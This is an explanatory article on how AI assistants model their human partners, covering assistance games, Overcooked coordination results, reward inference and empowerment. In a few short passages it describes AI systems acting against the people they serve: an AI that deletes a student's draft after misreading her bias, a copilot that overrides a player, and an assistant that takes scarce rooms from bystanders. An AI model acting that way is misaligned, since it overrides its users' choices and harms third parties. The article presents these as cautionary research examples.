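# Assumptions about human partners in human-AI collaboration and where they should come from

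## Why an AI needs assumptions about its human partner

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work on the same task and share its outcome. For instance, a robot fetches ingredients while someone cooks, or a coding assistant fills in one function while a programmer plans the next. What the AI should do depends on what the person wants and what they will do next. The AI cannot observe either directly, so it has to act on assumptions about both. Designers sometimes write these assumptions down as an explicit model and sometimes leave them implicit in the training. For example, an AI that trained only with copies of itself will act as though the person were another copy.

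Researchers describe these situations using terms from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions score well. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome and represents what a player wants. A *partner model* is the AI's guess at its human partner's policy. The *best response* to a partner's policy is the policy that scores highest when paired with it. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at another's expense. The players can still fail to coordinate, because many tasks have several equally good solutions that work only if both partners choose the same one. Each of these solutions is called a *convention*, such as driving on the left.

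A best response to an assumed partner is not guaranteed to work well with any other partner. How much this matters depends on the kind of game.

### Wrong expectations in competition and in cooperation

AI systems trained largely against other AI systems have beaten expert human players at Go and StarCraft, even though human habits were unfamiliar to them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) attributes this success to the games being competitive, and uses two small game trees to show why.

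The first tree is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI moves first, then the human. The AI avoids the left side because it foresees a damaging reply there, and goes right, where it expects the human to limit its score to 3. The human blunders and the AI gets 7. The AI's wrong expectation did it no harm, because an opponent's mistake can only raise its score above what it had planned for.

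In the second tree, both players receive the same reward. The AI goes left because the best outcome, worth 8, is there, and it expects the human to see this too. The human takes the wrong branch, and both get 1, the worst outcome available. As before, the AI wrongly assumed the human would play perfectly, and this time the pair scored 7 points less than they could have.

A general result in game theory underlies the first tree. A player in a two-player zero-sum game can adopt the minimax strategy, the one that does best against the most damaging replies. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), sound methods of training an AI against itself converge to this strategy, and in a balanced game it does not lose on average whatever the opponent does. The guarantee disappears once a game involves cooperation, even with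 unlimited computing power. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives a simple example in which two players must coordinate on one of two options. They fail because one has learned to choose *a* and the other *b*, although each strategy worked well with that player's own training partner.

The guarantee also holds only for an AI that prepares for the strongest opponent. An AI that departs from minimax play to exploit a weakness it believes its opponent has can lose if that belief is wrong, even in a zero-sum game.

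An AI in a cooperative game can protect itself by assuming the worst about its partner, but it then scores lower with reliable partners. Suppose the AI can choose between a safe option that always gives 3 points and a joint plan that gives 8 if the partner does their part and 1 if they do not. If the partner does their part with probability $p$, the joint plan gives $8p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 7p$ points on average, which exceeds 3 only when $p$ is above 2/7, or about 29%. An AI that assumes a perfect partner always chooses the joint plan, so it averages only 1.7 points with a partner who does their part one time in ten. An AI that assumes the worst always chooses the safe option, so with a partner who does their part nine times in ten, it averages 4.3 points less per round than the joint plan would give. Neither option is good for every value of $p$, so the right choice depends on how reliable the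 particular partner is.

### What there is to assume

A single probability was enough for that toy game, but ordinary tasks require more assumptions. These fall into five kinds, all of which arise when a household robot helps someone make dinner.

A robot helping a woman cook dinner needs some idea of her goal. The onions and carrots on the board could become a stew or a salad. Her goal also includes whatever else she cares about tonight, such as eating by seven or keeping the noise down while a child sleeps.

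Even if a robot knows which dish its human partner is cooking, it can't be sure what she will do next. Some cooks chop everything first, others start the pan straight away, and everyone sometimes opens the wrong drawer. So the robot has to assume something about how her actions follow from her goal. She may also act in order to tell the robot something. In a simulated cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human's best move at one point is to wait, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot about the recipe. Waiting doesn't advance the cooking, so it helps only if the robot treats the pause as a signal.

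A robot also needs assumptions about what its human partner knows and believes. If she opens the fridge for cream that somebody else finished yesterday, a robot that assumes she knows what is in the fridge will conclude that she wanted something else from that shelf. She may also be wrong about the robot, and carry a heavy pot across the room because she does not know that the robot can lift it.

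In a narrow kitchen, the two of them also need conventions about who steps aside and whether an empty bowl next to the stove means "fill this" or "wash this". People often settle such questions without discussion because one answer stands out. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of noon as a default time to meet, which game theorists call a focal point. When AI systems train only with each other, nothing steers them toward the answers that stand out to people. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game of hints, that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would understand straight away.

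Finally, the human partner changes over time. After a week with a robot that peels vegetables, she stops peeling them herself, so the robot's earlier model of her is out of date. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tests a version of this problem by simulating people who choose repeatedly among options and learn the payoffs as they go, while an assistant tries to help. The assistant reduced losses for most of these learners when it had the right model of how they learned. When it assumed they already knew the best option and missed it only through random slips, it could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

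Tasks differ in which of the five they leave open. A game with a published scoring rule settles the goal but leaves the other four open. When a person makes a request to a chatbot, the goal may be the main unknown.

### The assistance game

The standard formal model for the case of an unknown goal comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now mostly use the name *assistance game*: a common-payoff game in which only the human knows the reward at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the AI to serve the person's goal without acquiring it. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, and should not end up wanting coffee itself. The game consists of

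- a set of states $S$, the possible situations of the world;
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the AI (R for "robot");
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, where each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ encodes one thing the person might want;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive;
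- a starting distribution over states and values of $\theta$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

Chance draws a starting state and a $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$ and the AI does not, although the AI knows how likely each $\theta$ was beforehand. Both then act, step after step, and each observes what the other does. In the Minecraft building game of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, for instance, $\theta$ is the house the player has in mind, one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. A human policy $\pi_H$ and an AI policy $\pi_R$ together earn the shared return

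$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the average discounted total over $T$ steps.

There are two unknown quantities in this expression, one policy for each player. Fix the human's policy and the problem becomes much simpler. Laidlaw and colleagues let the human's choice depend on the state and on $\theta$, and write it $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. From the AI's side the person's behaviour is then part of how the world works:

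$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

What remains is one decision-maker in an environment with a hidden component, $\theta$. The technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and its solution is the best response to the assumed human. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Shah and colleagues (2020). The AI keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each possible goal and revises it after every human action by Bayes' rule:

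$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

The AI uses the assumed policy $\pi_H$ in both formulas, to predict what the person will do next and to draw conclusions from what they have just done. An error in the partner model therefore harms both the predictions and the conclusions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The value of a batch is $\theta$ times the number of paperclips plus $1-\theta$ times the number of staples. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and makes the most valuable batch they can. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot infers that $\theta$ is above 0.5, with an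 average of 0.75, and its best response is to make 90 paperclips.

If the true $\theta$ is 0.52, the 90 paperclips are worth 46.8, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person can prevent this loss by making one of each herself. Her own batch is then worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that $\theta = 0.5$, the only value that fits its assumption about her, and makes 50 of each. Making one of each gives a higher total value for every $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55, so a person who understands the robot has good reason to stop behaving in the way it assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as a lone expert is not always the best way to teach a robot that expects a lone expert, and they tell designers to expect users to act differently.

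A person who teaches in this way chooses actions based on what the robot still has to learn. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore let the human's policy depend on the robot's current belief as well as on the state and $\theta$. The problem can still be reduced to one with a single decision-maker, provided that the model includes whatever the person's choices depend on, whether that is the robot's belief (if she teaches) or her own memory and habits (if she learns).

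Another approach is to fix neither policy and compute the best pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator gives both players their instructions. They add that its solution is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$. Real people receive no such instructions, and when several pairs of policies are equally good, the AI still has to guess which one the person is following.

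Guessing how a partner will behave is hard even when both players have identical interests. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a human and an assistant who repeatedly play the same short game. They have to work out a common language from each other's actions, while those same actions also earn the reward. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms bring the average reward close to at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. However, the assistant and the human each have their own algorithm, and the guarantee relies on the human following theirs, which is itself a strong assumption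 about the partner.

### The Overcooked test kitchen

Many experiments on these questions use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built to make coordination difficult. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. At every timestep a player takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on the square in front. A round usually lasts 400 timesteps.

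Both players see the whole kitchen and know the scoring, so the goal is never in doubt. But the AI can misjudge how its partner moves, which conventions they follow and how they adapt. Carroll and colleagues describe a typical failure. A human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. The efficient split is for the human to turn back for the onion and the AI to deliver the soup, but the human is visibly about to take a dish. An AI that expects an optimal partner still heads for its own dish, and the pot stays unfilled.

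*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still uses all five standard kitchens with the original 20-point reward. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) separates low-level coordination (keeping out of each other's way) from high-level coordination (dividing up the work). The scores in the table come from *OvercookedV2* (2025), in which Gessler, Ellis and colleagues trained ten agents separately, each with copies of itself as partners (*self-play*), and then paired them with one another.

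| Layout | What it tests | Score with own copy | Score with another agent | Score with another agent, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight shared space | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing the job that one's side of the kitchen makes easy | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction around a single loop | 214 | 96 | 198 |
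| Forced Coordination | Sharing the work when neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Finding the trick of passing onions over the counter | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The last column helps show what the kitchen can measure. Gessler and colleagues repeated the training but started each round from situations that arose when different agents played together. The agents still never trained with a different partner, so they had no chance to agree on conventions, but they recovered most of the lost points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that these agents had failed mainly because they faced unfamiliar situations, and much less because their conventions clashed. The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, the varied starts also raised an agent's score with its own copy, to 269, so the gap between that score and its score with other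 agents shrank only from 118 points to 71.

All of these pairings were between AI agents, and a person can behave in even less familiar ways. Gessler and colleagues also tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, the easiest kitchen, the agents stopped making progress when the human left plates on several counters. They stood in corners, or picked up the same onion and put it down again. A low score with a human partner can therefore come from wrong assumptions about people or from inexperience with the situations people create, and an experiment has to distinguish between the two.

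Designers can get better assumptions about people from several sources. They can use a theory of how people choose, or train a model on recordings of people doing the task. They can invent a varied set of training partners without using human data, or combine human data with planning towards a goal. They can also have the AI ask the person questions and revise its expectations during the task. For conversational assistants, they can have a language model play the user. If the goal is unknown, all of these approaches start with the same problem, that one action can serve many goals.

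## Why observed behaviour does not by itself reveal a person's goals

Every morning, a woman takes tea from an office kitchen where tea and coffee are both free. An assistant that stocks the kitchen would probably conclude that she likes tea. That conclusion is safe only if she tends to choose what she likes, and the assistant cannot tell whether she does from her choices alone.

### A reward and a planner

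In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split the explanation of a person's behaviour into her reward $R$, which represents what she wants, and her *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains everything about how she gets from wanting something to acting, including her biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy she follows. The AI observes $\pi$ and has to work out $R$.

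At least three pairs fit the tea drinker, and each calls for different help.

| Who she might be | Reward | Planner | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational tea lover | Tea 1, coffee −1 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Keep the tea in stock |
| A perverse coffee lover | Tea −1, coffee 1 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Hand her a coffee |
| A creature of habit | Both 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Stock whichever drink is cheaper |

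Nobody would take the perverse coffee lover seriously, but that judgement rests on a general belief about people, not on observations of this woman. The possibility that she acts out of habit is more realistic and harder to deal with. If she does, her choices do not depend on the reward, so they are consistent with any reward. She might enjoy coffee far more but never have thought of trying it.

Watching a tea drinker for longer does not reveal whether she chooses what she likes most or what she likes least. Suppose the tea runs out one day and she drinks water instead of coffee. A rational person does this if she prefers water to coffee, and a perverse person, who picks what she likes least, does it if she prefers coffee to water. The same ambiguity exists for every pair of a planner $p$, which maps rewards to behaviour, and a reward $R$. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward as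 its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so the pairs $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ predict the same action in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows a person's complete policy and how the environment works, so it can predict everything she does and has nothing left to learn by watching her. Even then, her behaviour is compatible with any reward. For every policy and every reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, namely the one that returns the policy whatever reward it receives.

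Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the usual name for inferring a reward from behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes also stays the same. A more serious ambiguity arises when several rewards would make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. An AI can resolve this by observing the person in enough different environments, provided that she acts optimally in all of them. If she might not, each new environment also adds new ways she could be irrational.

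The resulting mistakes can be large. Suppose the assistant has to pour one drink, using the rewards in the first two rows of the table. Pouring the wrong drink earns 2 points less than pouring the right one. If the assistant pours tea with probability $q$, its average loss is $2(1-q)$ with the tea lover and $2q$ with the coffee lover. For any $q$, at least one of these losses is 1 or more, and 1 is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an AI does, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

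### Why the simplest explanation is no safer

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not help infer a person's goals from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Anyone who has a pair that fits can produce the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three useless pairs are almost exactly that simple, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines:

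- a planner that always returns the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- the negative of that greedy planner with the negative of that reward.

The second pair assumes that a person wants to do everything she does. If she trips on the stairs, she wanted to trip, so an AI that accepted this explanation would never correct a mistake. Choosing the simpler pair also fails to separate a sensible pair from its mirror image, which reverses both her goals and how she pursues them but adds only two minus signs.

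A sensible pair is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. For a planner to include this effect as a bias, it has to specify the size of the effect for each good. The useless pairs need no such numbers, because no action is a mistake under the first two and every action is a mistake under the third. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this length comparison as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, such as evidence that people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, about which choices are rational.

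The result on simplicity also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward need only short programs. The more important assumption is that the planner can be any function from rewards to policies. A designer who rules out some planners in advance avoids the result, but only by assuming something about people that does not come from observing their behaviour.

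### What would settle the question

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. Under their result, an AI can infer goals once it has such assumptions, but it cannot learn all of the assumptions from behaviour.

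Evidence about how a person reaches her decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. She calls. She may want to win money and call because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. If Alice is human, they would first have to know which of her brain activity represents the cards, and working that out requires further assumptions.

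Inferring a person's goals from behaviour is difficult because the observer must find out how that person makes decisions, not because people are irrational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever prize she prefers, while an optimist risks it to head for the larger prize. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more about the optimist's goals than about the rational person's.

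### Learning the planner after adding an assumption

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a small assumption helps in inferring a person's goals. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A person would recognise the common tendency to underestimate how long work takes. An AI that attributed the behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

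Shah and colleagues wanted an AI to learn such biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In the first version, the AI has the person's true rewards for some tasks and can use them to learn how the person plans. In the second, it has no rewards, but they assumed that the person is close to optimal.

The tasks were randomly generated mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with positive or negative rewards on seven squares. There were six basic simulated demonstrators: one that planned optimally and five that had a bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version that chose better actions more often, but not always, making twelve in all. The AI received 8,000 example policies and modelled the planner with a neural network that plans approximately. After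 training the network, Shah and colleagues adjusted the rewards until it reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour. In the second version, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

They scored each method by having an optimal planner pursue the inferred reward and measuring what share of the maximum true reward it earned. The averages over the twelve demonstrators were as follows.

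| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational (better actions more often, but not always) | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, true reward known for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| Learned planner that starts out optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the ambiguity in practice. This version used the same data and the same kind of network as the one above it, and differed only in not assuming that people are roughly competent. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and used each method to predict what the demonstrator would do next, this version was right 72.4% of the time for the optimal demonstrator, compared with 63.6% for the version that started out optimal. It also predicted all five noise-free biased demonstrators better. So accurate predictions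 of what someone will do next are weak evidence that an AI has understood what they want.

With the extra assumptions, learning the planner earned 7 to 10 percentage points more than assuming noisy rationality. Shah and colleagues were cautious, because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner with the right assumption recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also beat both learned versions for every noise-free biased demonstrator, even though its assumption was slightly wrong for them. But it did very badly with some of the noisy ones, falling to 8.7% for two of them. Its overall average was only 71.9%, so the learned planners were safer across the whole set.

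This experiment used only simulated demonstrators, and the assumption that a demonstrator uses the same planner for every task suits them better than it suits real people. Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use rules of thumb specific to each. The first version also needs tasks for which somebody already knows what the person wants. A game with a fixed score meets this requirement, but a request to a general assistant often does not.

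### Helping without a guess at the goal

An assistant might avoid having to infer a goal by trying to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much her actions determine what happens next. If the assistant clears several paths, she can take whichever one she wants.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a person in state $s$ who is about to take a sequence of $T$ actions, $\vec{A}_T$, and end in state $S_T$, as

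$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} I(\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s), \qquad I(\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}_T, s).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, often counted in bits. The difference $I$, called mutual information, is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions. If each sequence of actions leads to one definite state, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

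Suppose the office coffee is in a locked cupboard. The woman can get tea or nothing, so her empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If the assistant unlocks the cupboard, she can also get coffee, and her empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Unlocking a second cupboard with the same coffee in it adds nothing. A machine that ignored her choice and dispensed a drink at random would give her 0 bits, because her actions would not affect the result. The assistant can calculate all of this without knowing which drink she prefers.

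Du and colleagues compared maximising empowerment with inferring the goal on a small grid. A simulated person tried to reach a goal square but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know the goal. In the harder of two main arrangements, the person started in the centre with a block on each side. When the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right, the person reached it in all 100 trials and needed 2.6 steps on average. The person reached the goal in only 55% of trials when neither candidate was right, and in 50% when the assistant treated every square as a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further information, and neither made progress. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time, but the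 person needed 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the list of candidates is short and correct.

In one study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls but could not see the landing site. Participants landed successfully in 17% of rounds with an ordinary copilot and in 33% with a copilot whose reward included a bonus for empowerment. The second copilot mostly slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer.

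This second experiment is weaker evidence for help without a known goal. Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site, so their training used the goal even though they could not see it. To make the computation fast enough, Du and colleagues also replaced empowerment with a rough substitute, the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random simulations. That measure would give the random drinks machine a high score, and they acknowledge that it assumes similar noise in every state. When they gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground, even when the player wants to land. This sometimes prevented any landing.

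### Empowerment measured from what people actually do

The maximum in the definition is hard to compute, and it counts things a person could do but never would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the person's next action and later states when both players follow their actual policies, added up over time:

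$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $s^+$ is a randomly chosen future state. This change matters for the tea drinker. If she takes tea on half of all mornings and coffee on the other half, that single choice contributes up to 1 bit. If she always takes tea, it contributes 0 bits whether or not the coffee is locked away, so the assistant has no reason to unlock it. Her habit, which hid her goal before, now also hides the value of giving her another option.

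A theorem in the same paper connects this quantity to what people want. With $J$ as the average reward of people whose goals vary, it states that

$$J \geq \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how closely people's choices follow their rewards. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a minimum for the average reward. The proof requires that people are noisily rational, that their goals spread evenly over all possible goals, that every state can be reached, and that the calculation looks far enough ahead. Assumptions about people's rewards and rationality thus return as soon as a designer wants a guarantee that the help is useful. The guarantee is also about an average over goals, so it offers nothing definite to one person with one goal.

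In the method's main test, which used Overcooked, a model that imitates recorded players took the place of a human. In the Cramped Room layout, the team scored 91 when it included the empowerment assistant, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, and 39 with one that inferred a reward. In Coordination Ring, where coordination was harder, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0, so the empowerment assistant helped very little.

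*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding assistants and tested the result with people. Programmers often complain that a suggestion starts well but continues past a point where they would have chosen something else. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops before the programmer's next real choice.

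Their method needs only existing programs. It cuts a program off at a random point and asks a language model how probable each possible length of the remaining text is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ for which

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. In the study with people, $\eta$ was 4, so the stretch continued as long as its total probability stayed above 1/16. If every token (a word or piece of a word) had a probability of 90%, the assistant would learn to write 26 of them. If the next token had a probability of only 5%, it would learn to stop before it. The link with empowerment is that an action cannot carry more information about the future than the uncertainty in the action itself. Where the programmer's next words are predictable, typing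 them gives her little influence, so the assistant types them for her.

Eighteen people worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with the empowerment assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long. Participants also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance. The preference may therefore come mostly from fewer and shorter interruptions. That is still a real benefit, but it is little evidence that the assistant helped people write better programs.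 Ellis and colleagues measured success with a language model in the programmer's place. In that test, an assistant based on a small Llama model more than doubled the rate of correct solutions compared with the strongest alternative.

### Who gains influence, and over what

An assistant that gives one person more options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can no longer arrange their own work. The assistant may not intend this, because it doesn't take the team's loss into account.

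Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant into small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment and measured how much influence the bystander lost compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. These percentages show how common the losses were, not how large. The simulated people also followed fixed policies, whereas a real team would complain or start booking earlier. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even in identical layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm, so designers have some control over the problem. They could add the bystander's empowerment to the objective, but would then have to decide how much each person's influence counts.

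Some goals require giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options would work against them. The same problem occurs in a game in which a spacecraft never lands.

A person can also have many options and still lose control in a way that matters to her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts someone as disempowered if she acts on distorted beliefs or on values that are not authentically her own. Conversation transcripts usually do not show a person's authentic values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Judging whether disempowerment has occurred requires information about the person's values, which empowerment methods try to do without.

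Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different outcome. Fetching milk raises a tea drinker's empowerment if tea with and without milk are separate states, but not if both are just "tea". The designer has to decide which outcomes count as different and how far ahead to look, and cannot sensibly do either without some idea of what people care about.

The method also still needs a model of the partner. Du and colleagues' assistant on the grid did not know the person's policy, but it assumed she could step into any free square next to her. Effective empowerment requires a much more detailed model, because it depends on how the person actually behaves. Ellis and colleagues use a language model's probabilities in place of the programmer's own. If a programmer intends something unusual at a point where most people would write the standard solution, the language model assigns the standard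 solution a high probability, and the assistant writes it, making the choice it was supposed to leave to her.

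## Assumptions taken from theories of human choice

An AI cannot infer a person's goals without assuming something about how those goals lead to actions. Designers have most often taken this assumption from theories of choice in economics and psychology. The simplest theory is that people always take the best action available. An AI that relies on it cannot recognize a person's mistakes, so it concludes that someone who takes a wrong turn wanted to go that way.

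### Noisy rationality

Most researchers therefore use *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which leaves room for mistakes. A person with goal $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,b))}.$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of the action, the total reward she can expect after taking it, and $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, so her behaviour gives no information about her goal. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, she takes the best action every time. In between, she makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

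Suppose a robot thinks a cook is equally likely to want a stew or a salad, and it watches her reach for either potatoes or lettuce. Whichever dish she wants, the ingredient that fits is worth 1 more to her than the other. She then takes the fitting ingredient with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$, which is 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 5$. If she takes the potatoes and the robot assumes $\beta = 1$, Bayes' rule gives

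$$P(\text{stew} \mid \text{potatoes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73.$$

The same calculation at $\beta = 5$ gives 0.993.

Suppose the robot assumes $\beta = 5$ but she acts at $\beta = 1$. She takes the wrong ingredient 27% of the time, rather than the roughly 0.7% that the robot's model predicts, and each time the robot becomes 99.3% sure of the wrong dish.

This matters when the robot decides whether to start cooking. Suppose starting the right dish gains 1 point, starting the wrong one loses 20, and waiting gains nothing. The robot estimates its odds of being right at $e^\beta$ to 1, so it should start only if it thinks a mistake loses fewer than $e^\beta$ points. That limit is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 148 at $\beta = 5$. A robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ therefore waits, while one that assumes $\beta = 5$ starts cooking and expects to gain 0.86 points,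 but actually loses 4.6 on average.

The opposite error does less damage. If she acts at $\beta = 5$ and the robot assumes 1, it needs five such actions in a row to become as confident as it should have been after one. The robot learns slowly but rarely becomes sure of something false.

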